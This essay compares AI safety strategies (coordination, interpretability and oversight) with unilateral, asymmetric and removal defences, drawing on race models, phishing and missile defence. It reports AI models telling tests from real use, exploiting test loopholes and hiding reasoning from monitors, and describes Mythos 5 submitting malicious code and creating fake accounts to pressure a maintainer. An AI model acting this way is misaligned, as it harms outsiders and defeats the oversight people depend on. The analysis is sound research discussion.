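# AI safety strategies that mirror the problem they address, and the alternatives

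## What it means for a strategy to mirror its problem

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. People who work on these risks usually start by describing what goes wrong and then propose a remedy, which is often the reverse of the problem. For example, companies fail to coordinate, so they should coordinate. Nobody can see what goes on inside a model, so researchers should learn to look. A model may deceive its testers, so the testers should check it more closely.

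A mirroring strategy supplies exactly what people say a problem lacks. The term is not established, and the pattern is an observation that still needs testing. It matters because there are other kinds of fixes. Suppose a town keeps losing houses to fire, and people complain that the fires go unnoticed. Posting more lookouts would be the mirroring strategy, but the town could also build in brick, and the complaint does not show which is the better use of its money.

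### Three problems and the fixes they suggest

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete with one another, and caution takes time. Suppose two developers each choose between working carefully and racing. Using invented numbers, each scores 3 if both are careful and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each developer scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and score 1 when they could have scored 3. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same pressure. He writes that each developer may worry that another will gain power or market share, and that this worry pushes each of them to take greater risks. Adding developers, he says, tends to make the problem worse.

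Some of the companies racing to build AI say they would like to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Within days, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies were backing the call. Such statements are easy to make, and they do not prove that any of these companies would hold back if a rival did. Still, the natural fix is coordination through common standards, agreed limits on speed, and somebody to check that companies comply. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the agreement would probably have to be international, because getting the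 risk very low would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

Opacity is a different kind of problem. An automatic procedure produces a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and reading those numbers does not tell anyone why the model acts as it does. The strategy that mirrors this problem is interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on the ability to look inside it, how carefully the developer trains it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Of these, at least careful training could help even if nobody learned to interpret the resulting model.

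Models may also mislead the people who test them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that models now more commonly tell test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A model's recognition that it is probably in a test is usually called evaluation awareness. Testers have also found outright deception. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that models had taken unsanctioned actions against outsiders during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reported, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. The episode shows that a model can deceive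 people in the course of a task, but it doesn't show a model deceiving its testers, because the target was a stranger.

Oversight is the strategy that mirrors the problem of deception. It means having people or other AI systems check an AI system's outputs, reasoning or actions. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides the work into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, explicitly infer the need for oversight from the problem: "Alignment is not solved, so oversight" becomes more and more critical. They also report that many of the properties that let people monitor a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

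### Four kinds of strategy, and a way to sort them

There are three alternatives to mirroring. One is unilateral defence, which is protection that one actor can put in place without the consent of rivals or attackers. For example, after the Mythos 5 incident, AISI investigated why the model misbehaved, but it also tightened its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which it runs tests, on the principle that the sandbox must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves. If a sandbox really is closed, it works even when nobody understands the model.

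A strategy is asymmetric if each further unit of effort put into it adds more work for the attacker or deceiver than for the defender. Encryption is the textbook case. A thief who tries every possible key of *n* bits may need up to 2ⁿ guesses, so one extra bit doubles the thief's work but adds next to nothing to the owner's.

A removal strategy changes the system or its incentives so that the problem no longer arises. A fine of 2 points on racing would do this for the two developers above. Racing against a careful rival would then yield 2, less than the 3 for taking care, and racing against another racer would yield −1, less than the 0 for taking care. Each developer would be careful without having to trust the other. However, somebody must have the power to fine them both, and much of the original difficulty may reappear in establishing that power.

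Proposals can be sorted by what they act on, whose consent they need, and which side bears the greater burden as both try harder. A mirroring strategy acts on the failure as people describe it, while a removal strategy acts on its cause. Containment, a common form of unilateral defence, limits the damage without changing the failure or its cause.

Each stage of Amodei's plan for slowing down needs the consent of more parties. The first step gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to a company, and Anthropic committed to that on its own. Common safety standards and speed limits need the consent of the other companies in democratic countries, plus help from governments where the law is an obstacle. The last step also needs the consent of authoritarian governments.

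The relevant comparison is between the resources each side needs for its next step, not the total each has used. A defender may use far more resources than an attacker overall and still be well placed if the attacker's next step takes more than the defender's. Developers in a race are not, strictly speaking, attackers and defenders, so the useful comparison there is between the resources needed to break an agreement secretly and those needed to detect the breach.

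Many proposals fall into more than one category. Embedded evaluators are a form of oversight, and so a mirroring strategy, but a company can admit them without asking its rivals. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had delayed its own training. That delay also needed no rival's permission, but it is not unilateral defence, because it protects nobody from a model that a rival trains in the meantime.

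Amodei's "Race to the Top" is harder to classify. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If that is right, the strategy changes rivals' incentives without their agreement, which makes it partly a removal strategy. He concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the field.

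Carlsmith groups responses differently, by whether they make a given level of capability safer to develop, measure the risk, or restrain development. He counts both work on a model's motives and "hardening" the wider world against rogue AI as safety. The three questions separate the two, since a hardened world helps even when the work on motives has failed.

### Phishing: one problem, several answers

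Phishing is the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software. It is a good everyday example because employers have tried several ways to counter it, and some have published data.

If phishing is deception, the matching answer is detection, so employers teach staff to recognise fake messages. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this approach at a large Californian hospital system. In eight monthly rounds during 2023, the hospital sent simulated phishing emails, in ten designs, to 19,789 employees. The researchers had randomly assigned the employees to five groups. Those in four groups saw some form of lesson whenever they clicked the link, while those in the control group saw only an error page.

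On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. A notice about Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients and a supposed change to the vacation policy from 30.8%, so an attacker can gain about 29 points by writing a better email. Training made almost no difference on the vacation email, where the trained groups clicked at rates between 29.9% and 32.0% and the control group at 31.0%. The share of employees who had clicked on at least one email rose from 9.7% after one month to 56% after eight.

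Part of the reason is that over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, though people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with. The trial covered a single employer, counted clicks rather than surrendered passwords, and did not examine whether training makes staff quicker to report an attack. Even so, it is strong evidence against relying on the usual lessons. Ho and colleagues suggest that technical measures would probably be a better use of the money.

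An employer can instead assume that somebody will click a phishing link, and limit the damage without making anyone harder to fool. It can restrict what each account can access, so that a thief who gets into a receptionist's account finds the appointment book but not the payroll, and it can cut off a stolen account quickly.

A hardware security key stops a phishing attack even when the employee is fooled. The key is a small device that holds a separate secret for each website where its owner has registered it. At login, the browser passes the site's address to the key, and the key signs a one-time challenge with the secret for that address. A look-alike site has a different address, so the key has no secret for it, even if the owner believes the site is real. The short numeric codes that many services use lack this protection, because a person can type a code into a fake page and the thief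 can enter it on the real one before it expires.

Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure company, described such an attack on its employees, who used such keys. On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages in under a minute. The messages pointed to a fake login page at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes before. Three employees typed in their passwords. The attacker tried those passwords on the real login page but could not log in without the employees' keys.

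Other defences also helped. Employees began reporting the messages within about a minute, the security team reset the three passwords and closed open sessions, and the hosting provider took the fake page down 37 minutes after the attack began. The page was also built to deliver remote-control software to the victim's machine, which a login key can't prevent. Nobody got that far, and Cloudflare says its other software would have blocked the installation. Cloudflare sells several of the products it praises, but the failed logins are good evidence for the key even if one doubts the company's other claims.

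Larger employers report similar results. Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had seen no reported or confirmed account takeovers among more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring keys in early 2017. *USDA Stops Credential Phishing with FIDO Authentication*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes the same family of login methods at the Department of Agriculture, which has about 40,000 staff according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard. These accounts have no control group, so they are weaker statistical evidence than the hospital trial, but they do offer a mechanism that explains why the takeovers should stop.

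| Measure | What it acts on | Whose consent it needs | Who pays more as both sides try harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | Each person's judgement of a message | The employer's, plus the attention of every employee | The defender: a new lure takes one email, a new lesson takes everyone's time |
| Limits on each account | What a thief can reach | The employer's | Depends on how finely the employer can divide access without hampering work |
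| Reporting and blocking | The attack in progress | The employer's, and the hosting provider's for a takedown | Roughly even: reports are cheap, and so are new web addresses |
| Hardware key | The use of a stolen password | The employer's, once login systems support the standard | The attacker: a more persuasive message gains nothing at the login page |

By this test, the key is a removal strategy, an asymmetric one and, for the employer who buys it, a unilateral defence. But the employer can act alone only because browser makers and websites, which had little reason to resist coordinating, had already settled on a common standard. Even so, in 2018 KrebsOnSecurity found only a handful of high-profile sites that supported it.

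Whether the security key solved the problem also depends on how phishing is defined. Three people at Cloudflare were still fooled into giving up their passwords, but the passwords were useless to the thief. The key did nothing to stop phishing in the sense of deception, but it comes close to ending phishing in the sense of break-ins through stolen passwords. Both definitions are accurate, and the choice between them affects where money is spent.

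AI may not offer the same opportunity. Cloudflare controlled its own login page and could change how it worked, but nobody controls the race between AI developers in that way. An employer can also shut out a password thief, whereas a developer wants to use the model that might deceive its overseers. There are serious arguments for responding to such failures directly, and experiments on how people match fixes to problems bear on whether we should trust that habit. When is it sound to infer a matching fix from a problem, and when does doing so lead people to overlook a better option?

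## The case for answering the failure directly

### Coordination as the answer to a race

The case for coordination rests partly on a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The model describes a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which a team can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Each of *n* teams has a skill level, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

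A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, all teams choose the same safety level *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains ε*se*/μ from the cut. It also loses ε/*n*, because it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now ε more likely to fail if it wins. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), which falls to zero when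 μ reaches *en*.

Extra teams make this worse because a team is harmed by its own recklessness only if it wins, and with many competitors it seldom expects to win.

Information changes the result. If each team knows its own skill, the weaker ones take more risks to make up for it. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team looks at the gap between itself and the runner-up, Δ, and takes only as much care as that gap allows, which is Δ/*e*. A close race is then a dangerous one. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

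| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for a lot, because the weak teams take the risks but rarely come first in a large field. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

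Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should build trust, share discoveries, merge, or agree to take more care than they would at equilibrium. They also suggest steering research towards methods where recklessness brings little advantage, which is closer to a removal strategy. Their model doesn't include a stage where teams can make a deal, so it explains why teams would want one but doesn't show that it would hold.

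*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to that question with a model in which two firms respond to each other over time, each free to speed up or pause at any point. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, even without a government to enforce it. At intermediate risk, either can be an equilibrium.

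Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and that safety knowledge advances at half the top speed of capability. Racing then adds 10 percentage points to annual profit growth compared with keeping capability level with safety. Two firms that start level with safety would both prefer joint pacing if racing carried a steady disaster risk of more than about 10% a year, though one might still gain by racing while the other kept pace with safety.

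Coordination looks most attractive at risk levels where either mutual safety or mutual racing can last. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a simple version in which each player is always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 points each. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster, so a player with a safe partner does better by being unsafe unless the risk of losing everything is above about 51.5%. Two unsafe players earn 68 each if they avoid disaster, while a safe player facing an unsafe one earns only 5.4, so neither unsafe player gains by becoming safe alone until the risk passes about 92%. Between those two risk levels, two unsafe players need help to become safe together, but once both are safe, neither has a reason to switch back.

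The two approaches lead to different conclusions about whether rivals should know each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms that stop for good, likewise finds that late information pushes the technology further into danger, and that with low trust every equilibrium ends in disaster. In the 2013 model the teams choose only once, so a leader that knows about its rival can work out how many precautions it can drop, and nobody can retaliate. AI companies release models repeatedly and watch one another closely, so the newer papers are probably the better guide, and their results support letting inspectors in.

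Many people inside the industry accept the argument. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies say that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

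Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to go further and halt the race. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI much smarter than people. They argue that such an AI could threaten everyone wherever it was built, so it isn't enough for cautious developers to stop, because less cautious ones would take the lead. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

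Their proposed coalition, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would also restrict research into better training methods, which they admit is usually a bad idea. They include this restriction because a cap on computing alone would not stop progress from better methods, which have been reducing the computing needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a run just under the limit would produce a model as capable as one that needs 243 times as much computing today.

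### Interpretability as the answer to opacity

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that many of the risks people associate with AI result from its opacity. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour from a model's workings, so they struggle to rule it out. They also struggle to prove that the danger is real, because nobody can observe a model thinking deceitful thoughts. The evidence therefore remains theoretical, and sceptics are unconvinced.

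Amodei also traces misuse to models' opacity. People can "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into giving help that its developer meant it to refuse, and the developer discovers each trick only by trying it or seeing somebody use it. Amodei thinks that if developers could see clearly how a model works, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He adds that opacity keeps AI out of some useful work, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain.

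Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI. Training rewards a model for behaviour that looks good, so good behaviour may only show that the model has learned to look good. A scan would be especially valuable as independent evidence, as long as nobody trained the model to produce good scans. He therefore warns developers against training on the output of interpretability tools, and against consulting the tools too often while adjusting a single model.

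Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei expected a true MRI of an AI model to take five to ten years, and worried that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

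Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its focus from fully understanding how models work to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now looks for misalignment that a model does not put into words, and for the causes of unwanted behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

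This may make the goal easier to reach, since a developer might be able to detect a lie without fully understanding the model that told it. But Anthropic did not seem close to reliable detection in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and that evaluation awareness might be more common, doubts that reliable detection ought to settle.

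### Oversight as the answer to deception

Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it does not recognise that it is being tested. If it never recognises tests, it has about a one in 70,000 chance of passing 50 of them, so a clean record is excellent evidence that the model is safe. If it instead recognises 98% of tests and always behaves well in those, it will pass all 50 about 82% of the time. The testers would then need a clean record on roughly 2,800 tests to get evidence as strong as 50 unrecognised tests would provide.

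The obvious response is to observe the model more effectively. Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. Developers can read the model's written reasoning and monitor it in real use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Asking the model about its intentions isn't enough. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may be informative but is unreliable.

It is less obvious how anyone could oversee a system more capable than themselves. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and researchers hope to exploit this. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still see whether the finished grid is correct. If an answer is too hard to check as a whole, the overseer may be able to check it in smaller steps. Another idea is debate, in which two strong models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Each can win by exposing the other's mistakes, and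 researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

Another approach is to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The weaker model will make mistakes, but the strong model might learn the intended task without copying them. Researchers can test this now with two models of different ability, using questions whose answers they already know. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents the company built to work on this problem outperformed human researchers. If so, the methods could improve quickly, although these tests differ from real use, where nobody may know the right answer.

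Oversight also depends on what the overseer can see. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a person who reads its written reasoning may see less of what matters. He takes this as a reason to inspect the model's internal activity directly, and on that view interpretability is becoming one of the overseer's tools.

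### The argument from root causes

The three cases share the premise that if a fix leaves the cause of a failure in place, the cause will eventually produce another failure that the fix doesn't cover. Recent incidents involving Anthropic's models illustrate this. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A badly configured test environment had let them reach the internet, and an engineer could correct that. But in the AISI test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project, the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so there was no faulty setting to correct.

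Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A better test environment would not fix either fault.

Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue against relying on defensive technology. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to stop. Even where defenders should eventually win, attackers may get capable AI before defenders finish repairing their systems. A superintelligent AI might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for. Preventing its creation would deal with all of these problems at once, without needing a separate defence for each.

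A mirroring strategy is also easy to explain, because the description of the problem already contains the solution. That makes it easier to find supporters and money. More than a thousand people from competing companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier* because its request is simple. Interpretability attracts support from several groups. Amodei recommends it to academics because much of the work needs little computing power, and to companies because customers in some industries will pay for explanations.

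These strategies also help funders and inspectors by giving them something to count, such as arithmetic operations in a training run or features in a model. But the count can become a poor measure of progress toward the goal. Finding thirty million features in a model is an impressive achievement, but it reveals little about whether the model will lie. The treaty proposal's limit on operations is a better measure because more computing tends to produce more capable models, but it becomes less useful as training methods improve.

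### When the missing thing is the cause

The root-cause argument works only if the lack people name caused the failure and somebody can supply what is missing. Scurvy meets both conditions because it comes from a lack of vitamin C, which lemons supply. Malaria doesn't meet the first, since patients lack quinine but so does everyone else, and draining a marsh can prevent the disease without any quinine.

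Coordination only partly passes the first test. In the 2013 model, any team can be completely safe by giving up some of its lead. But Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe. If they are right, even a developer with no rivals could build something disastrous. A slowdown provides time, but other work has to make use of it. Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too simple for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but that today's models make the extra time valuable. An indefinite halt depends less on other work, since it keeps the dangerous system from being built while the halt lasts.

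The case that opacity is the cause is weaker. In Amodei's own comparison, the doctor uses the scan to diagnose a disease and then prescribes a drug. A developer who finds a fault must still know how to correct it and be willing to delay a release while doing so. But a scan could also make the developer more willing to delay. Amodei thinks interpretability is the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence of danger, and that such evidence might just make a slowdown possible.

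Oversight fits the root-cause argument worst, because deception comes from something in a model's training rather than from a lack of oversight. Closer oversight may prevent a great deal of harm while leaving the tendency to deceive intact, and by the reasoning above, the model should then deceive wherever nobody is checking. Strictly applied, the argument favours changing how developers train models. The better defence of oversight is that nobody yet knows how to train the tendency out reliably, and researchers use oversight to find out whether they have succeeded.

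It is harder to judge whether anyone can supply what is missing, because the answer changes. In 2025 Amodei doubted that even companies in democratic countries could slow down together, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with your toe, but by September 2026 he was proposing such a slowdown. Felstead (2026) still warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust rules might prevent companies from agreeing to a pause. The companies' own view of the danger also matters, because pacing cannot last in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the risk is low, and real companies will presumably act on the risk they believe they face.

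Governments would also have to be persuaded, because a full halt protects nobody until enough of them agree to it. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development, though they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept sooner.

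## The case for defence that needs no agreement

Governments may take years to agree on a halt to AI development, or may never agree. People who favour unilateral defence want to make the world harder to harm whatever rivals, criminals or governments decide to do, much as a householder fits a better lock to keep out burglars.

### From differential development to defensive acceleration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended an early version of this idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He called it differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. The order in which inventions arrive is what matters on this view. Suppose a new weapon will be ready in 2030 and a defence against it in 2035. Developing the defence three years sooner, or the weapon three years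 later, would cut the exposed period from five years to two.

One foundation or government can pay to speed up a defence without anyone else's agreement, but delaying the weapon works only if everyone who might build it holds back. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that this much coordination may be hard to achieve.

Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses on speeding up defences. He set out his position in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls the position "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though the *d* also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. His review a year later, *d/acc* (2025), gives the aim as building technology that shifts the offence–defence balance towards defence without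 giving central authorities more power. The offence–defence balance is how much effort a defender needs to offset a given amount of attacking effort. His examples include secure operating systems, faster vaccines, and solar panels and batteries that make a place less dependent on distant suppliers.

Buterin thinks good defences also lead to better politics. Switzerland is hard to invade, and he believes this helped its people keep a decentralised government. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of fighting and then rule by whoever is strongest. Defences can also reduce the need for coercion, since police have less reason to monitor people's messages if hackers can't do much damage.

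### Why its supporters distrust central control

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen discusses Buterin's complaint that many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Buterin worries that the people in charge may cause the harm themselves. He says that research funded by several governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

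Rules can also go out of date quickly. California's bill SB-1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a model comparable to the best for about $6 million. He also considers voluntary restraint unstable, because whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked for a time in some fields, including nuclear weapons, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

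To find out whether others shared his distrust, Buterin ran nine social media polls on whether people would rather let a single body develop advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run currency, so they would naturally dislike a monopoly. The polls are also poor evidence for doing without agreement, because a ten-year delay for everyone would require widespread agreement.

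Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, support a similar policy for different reasons. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a company that aligns its own model protects nobody from a person who uses somebody else's, and attempts to keep capable models out of the wrong hands will often fail. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences and write that it "must become central".

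They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than model capabilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in many high-stakes settings adoption lags decades behind invention, partly because organisations are right to be cautious. For instance, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. Slow adoption would give society time to prepare.

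However, slow adoption would also hold back defenders. A hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take just as long to replace its insecure computers, while a criminal can use a new model without testing it first. Slow adoption therefore offers more protection from harms that come through ordinary use, such as sudden job losses, than from deliberate attacks.

Someone still has to pay for a defence that needs no agreement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* proposes ways to improve resilience without sweeping new government powers, but it also has to explain why governments have been reluctant to invest in them. Nielsen's explanation is that safety is often a public good, so people benefit whether or not they pay and the market supplies too little. The companies that made Covid vaccines captured almost none of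 the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A power company, for example, would then have a financial reason to secure its computers. This would require legislation but not the consent of any rival or attacker.

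Buterin found one criticism from AI safety researchers especially convincing: there isn't time to build all these defences if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three. If liability proved too weak, he proposes a "soft pause". Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep working, and these bodies could withhold their signatures to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

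That answer brings back the need for agreement, since governments and chip makers would have to set up the system together. Buterin calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what needs a supercomputer today. He would use the extra time to build defences. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports this combination with a model in which harms become harder to repair as a technology grows. Going slowly then lets people learn how dangerous the technology is and fix its problems while it is still small.

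### When defence wins

Speeding up a defence achieves little if attackers can cheaply get around it. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, addressed this problem in 1985 when he proposed criteria for deciding whether to build the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles that the United States was researching. Matthew Costlow's *A Curious Criterion* (2022) sets out the criteria. The shield had to be effective, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin". By this Nitze meant that extra defence should be cheap enough to leave the other side with no incentive to add extra offence.

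Suppose, to use invented figures, that a missile costs $10 million, an interceptor costs $4 million, and the defender fires two interceptors at every incoming object.

| Attacker's next step | Cost to attacker | Cost to defender |
|---|---|---|
| One more missile with one warhead | $10 million | $8 million |
| One more missile with ten warheads | $25 million | $80 million |
| One more decoy that looks like a warhead | $1 million | $8 million |

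The shield passes the test against ordinary missiles and fails it against the other two. Since the attacker can choose, the defence has to pass against the attacker's best option. If the defender spends $400 million on a radar that can recognise decoys, countering each extra decoy costs almost nothing, and the shield passes against decoys too. But if one $10 million missile can destroy the radar, the shield fails the requirement to survive an attack.

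In an earlier American debate about missile defence, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that missiles with several warheads were the best way to get through any future Soviet defences, according to a history from the National Academies. A heavy attack with such missiles would certainly have overwhelmed the defences of the time.

People can disagree widely about costs, especially for systems that nobody has built. A Soviet source claimed in 1985 that effective countermeasures to Reagan's shield would cost only 1–2% as much as the shield. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that countermeasures would cost far more than critics supposed. Even an agreed figure of this kind would not settle Nitze's test, because it compares total costs rather than the cost of each side's next addition.

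Costlow thinks that failing the cost criterion should not be enough to rule out a defence. The United States still buys aircraft carriers at about $13 billion each, even though a weapon that could sink one costs far less. A shield that stopped ten North Korean warheads on their way to American cities would be worth having even if the interceptors cost more than the warheads. An attacker may also run out of money. In the example above, an enemy who could afford only 50 decoys would force the defender to spend $400 million, which a rich country would gladly pay to save a city.

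Costlow is right about whether a defence is worth having, but Nitze's test is better for predicting what happens if both sides keep adding to their forces. This matters most when the attacker can keep going for a long time, as a large state or an AI system running many copies of itself can. A defence that passes the test, as encryption does, is an asymmetric strategy.

### Where AI may favour the attacker

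Defending people against persuasion may be harder than manipulating them. The computer engineer Wei Dai made this point in reply to Buterin, drawing on his earlier LessWrong post *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. An AI system can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, because success is easy to measure by whether the person now believes or does what the manipulator wanted. Training an AI to protect people is harder, because nobody has a reliable way to tell manipulation from useful information or honest argument. Someone could escape manipulation by cutting off all contact with others, but would then lose the conversations that help people correct their mistakes.

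Buterin bases his hopes for this kind of defence partly on tools such as Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree approve of the correction. This can work for public claims, but there is no crowd to check a private conversation with a chatbot.

Another response is to limit what a persuaded person can do, as the security key did for employees who fell for a phishing message. A bank can require two employees to approve a large transfer, so that a fraudster has to fool both. A similar safeguard is harder to imagine for a voter, or for someone whom a machine has gradually talked into different values. Dai also doubts that AI will favour decentralisation. Copies of one AI system may coordinate more easily than people do, which would help their owner take over more of the economy.

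Defensive tools can help attackers too. Nielsen expects it to be hard to sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones, since most have both uses and many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who raised a similar problem in 1955. He thought the parts of technology were too intertwined for anyone to suppress only the harmful ones, and that attempts to keep military science separate and secret succeeded for perhaps half a decade. If he was right, speeding up work on a defence may also speed up work on the attack.

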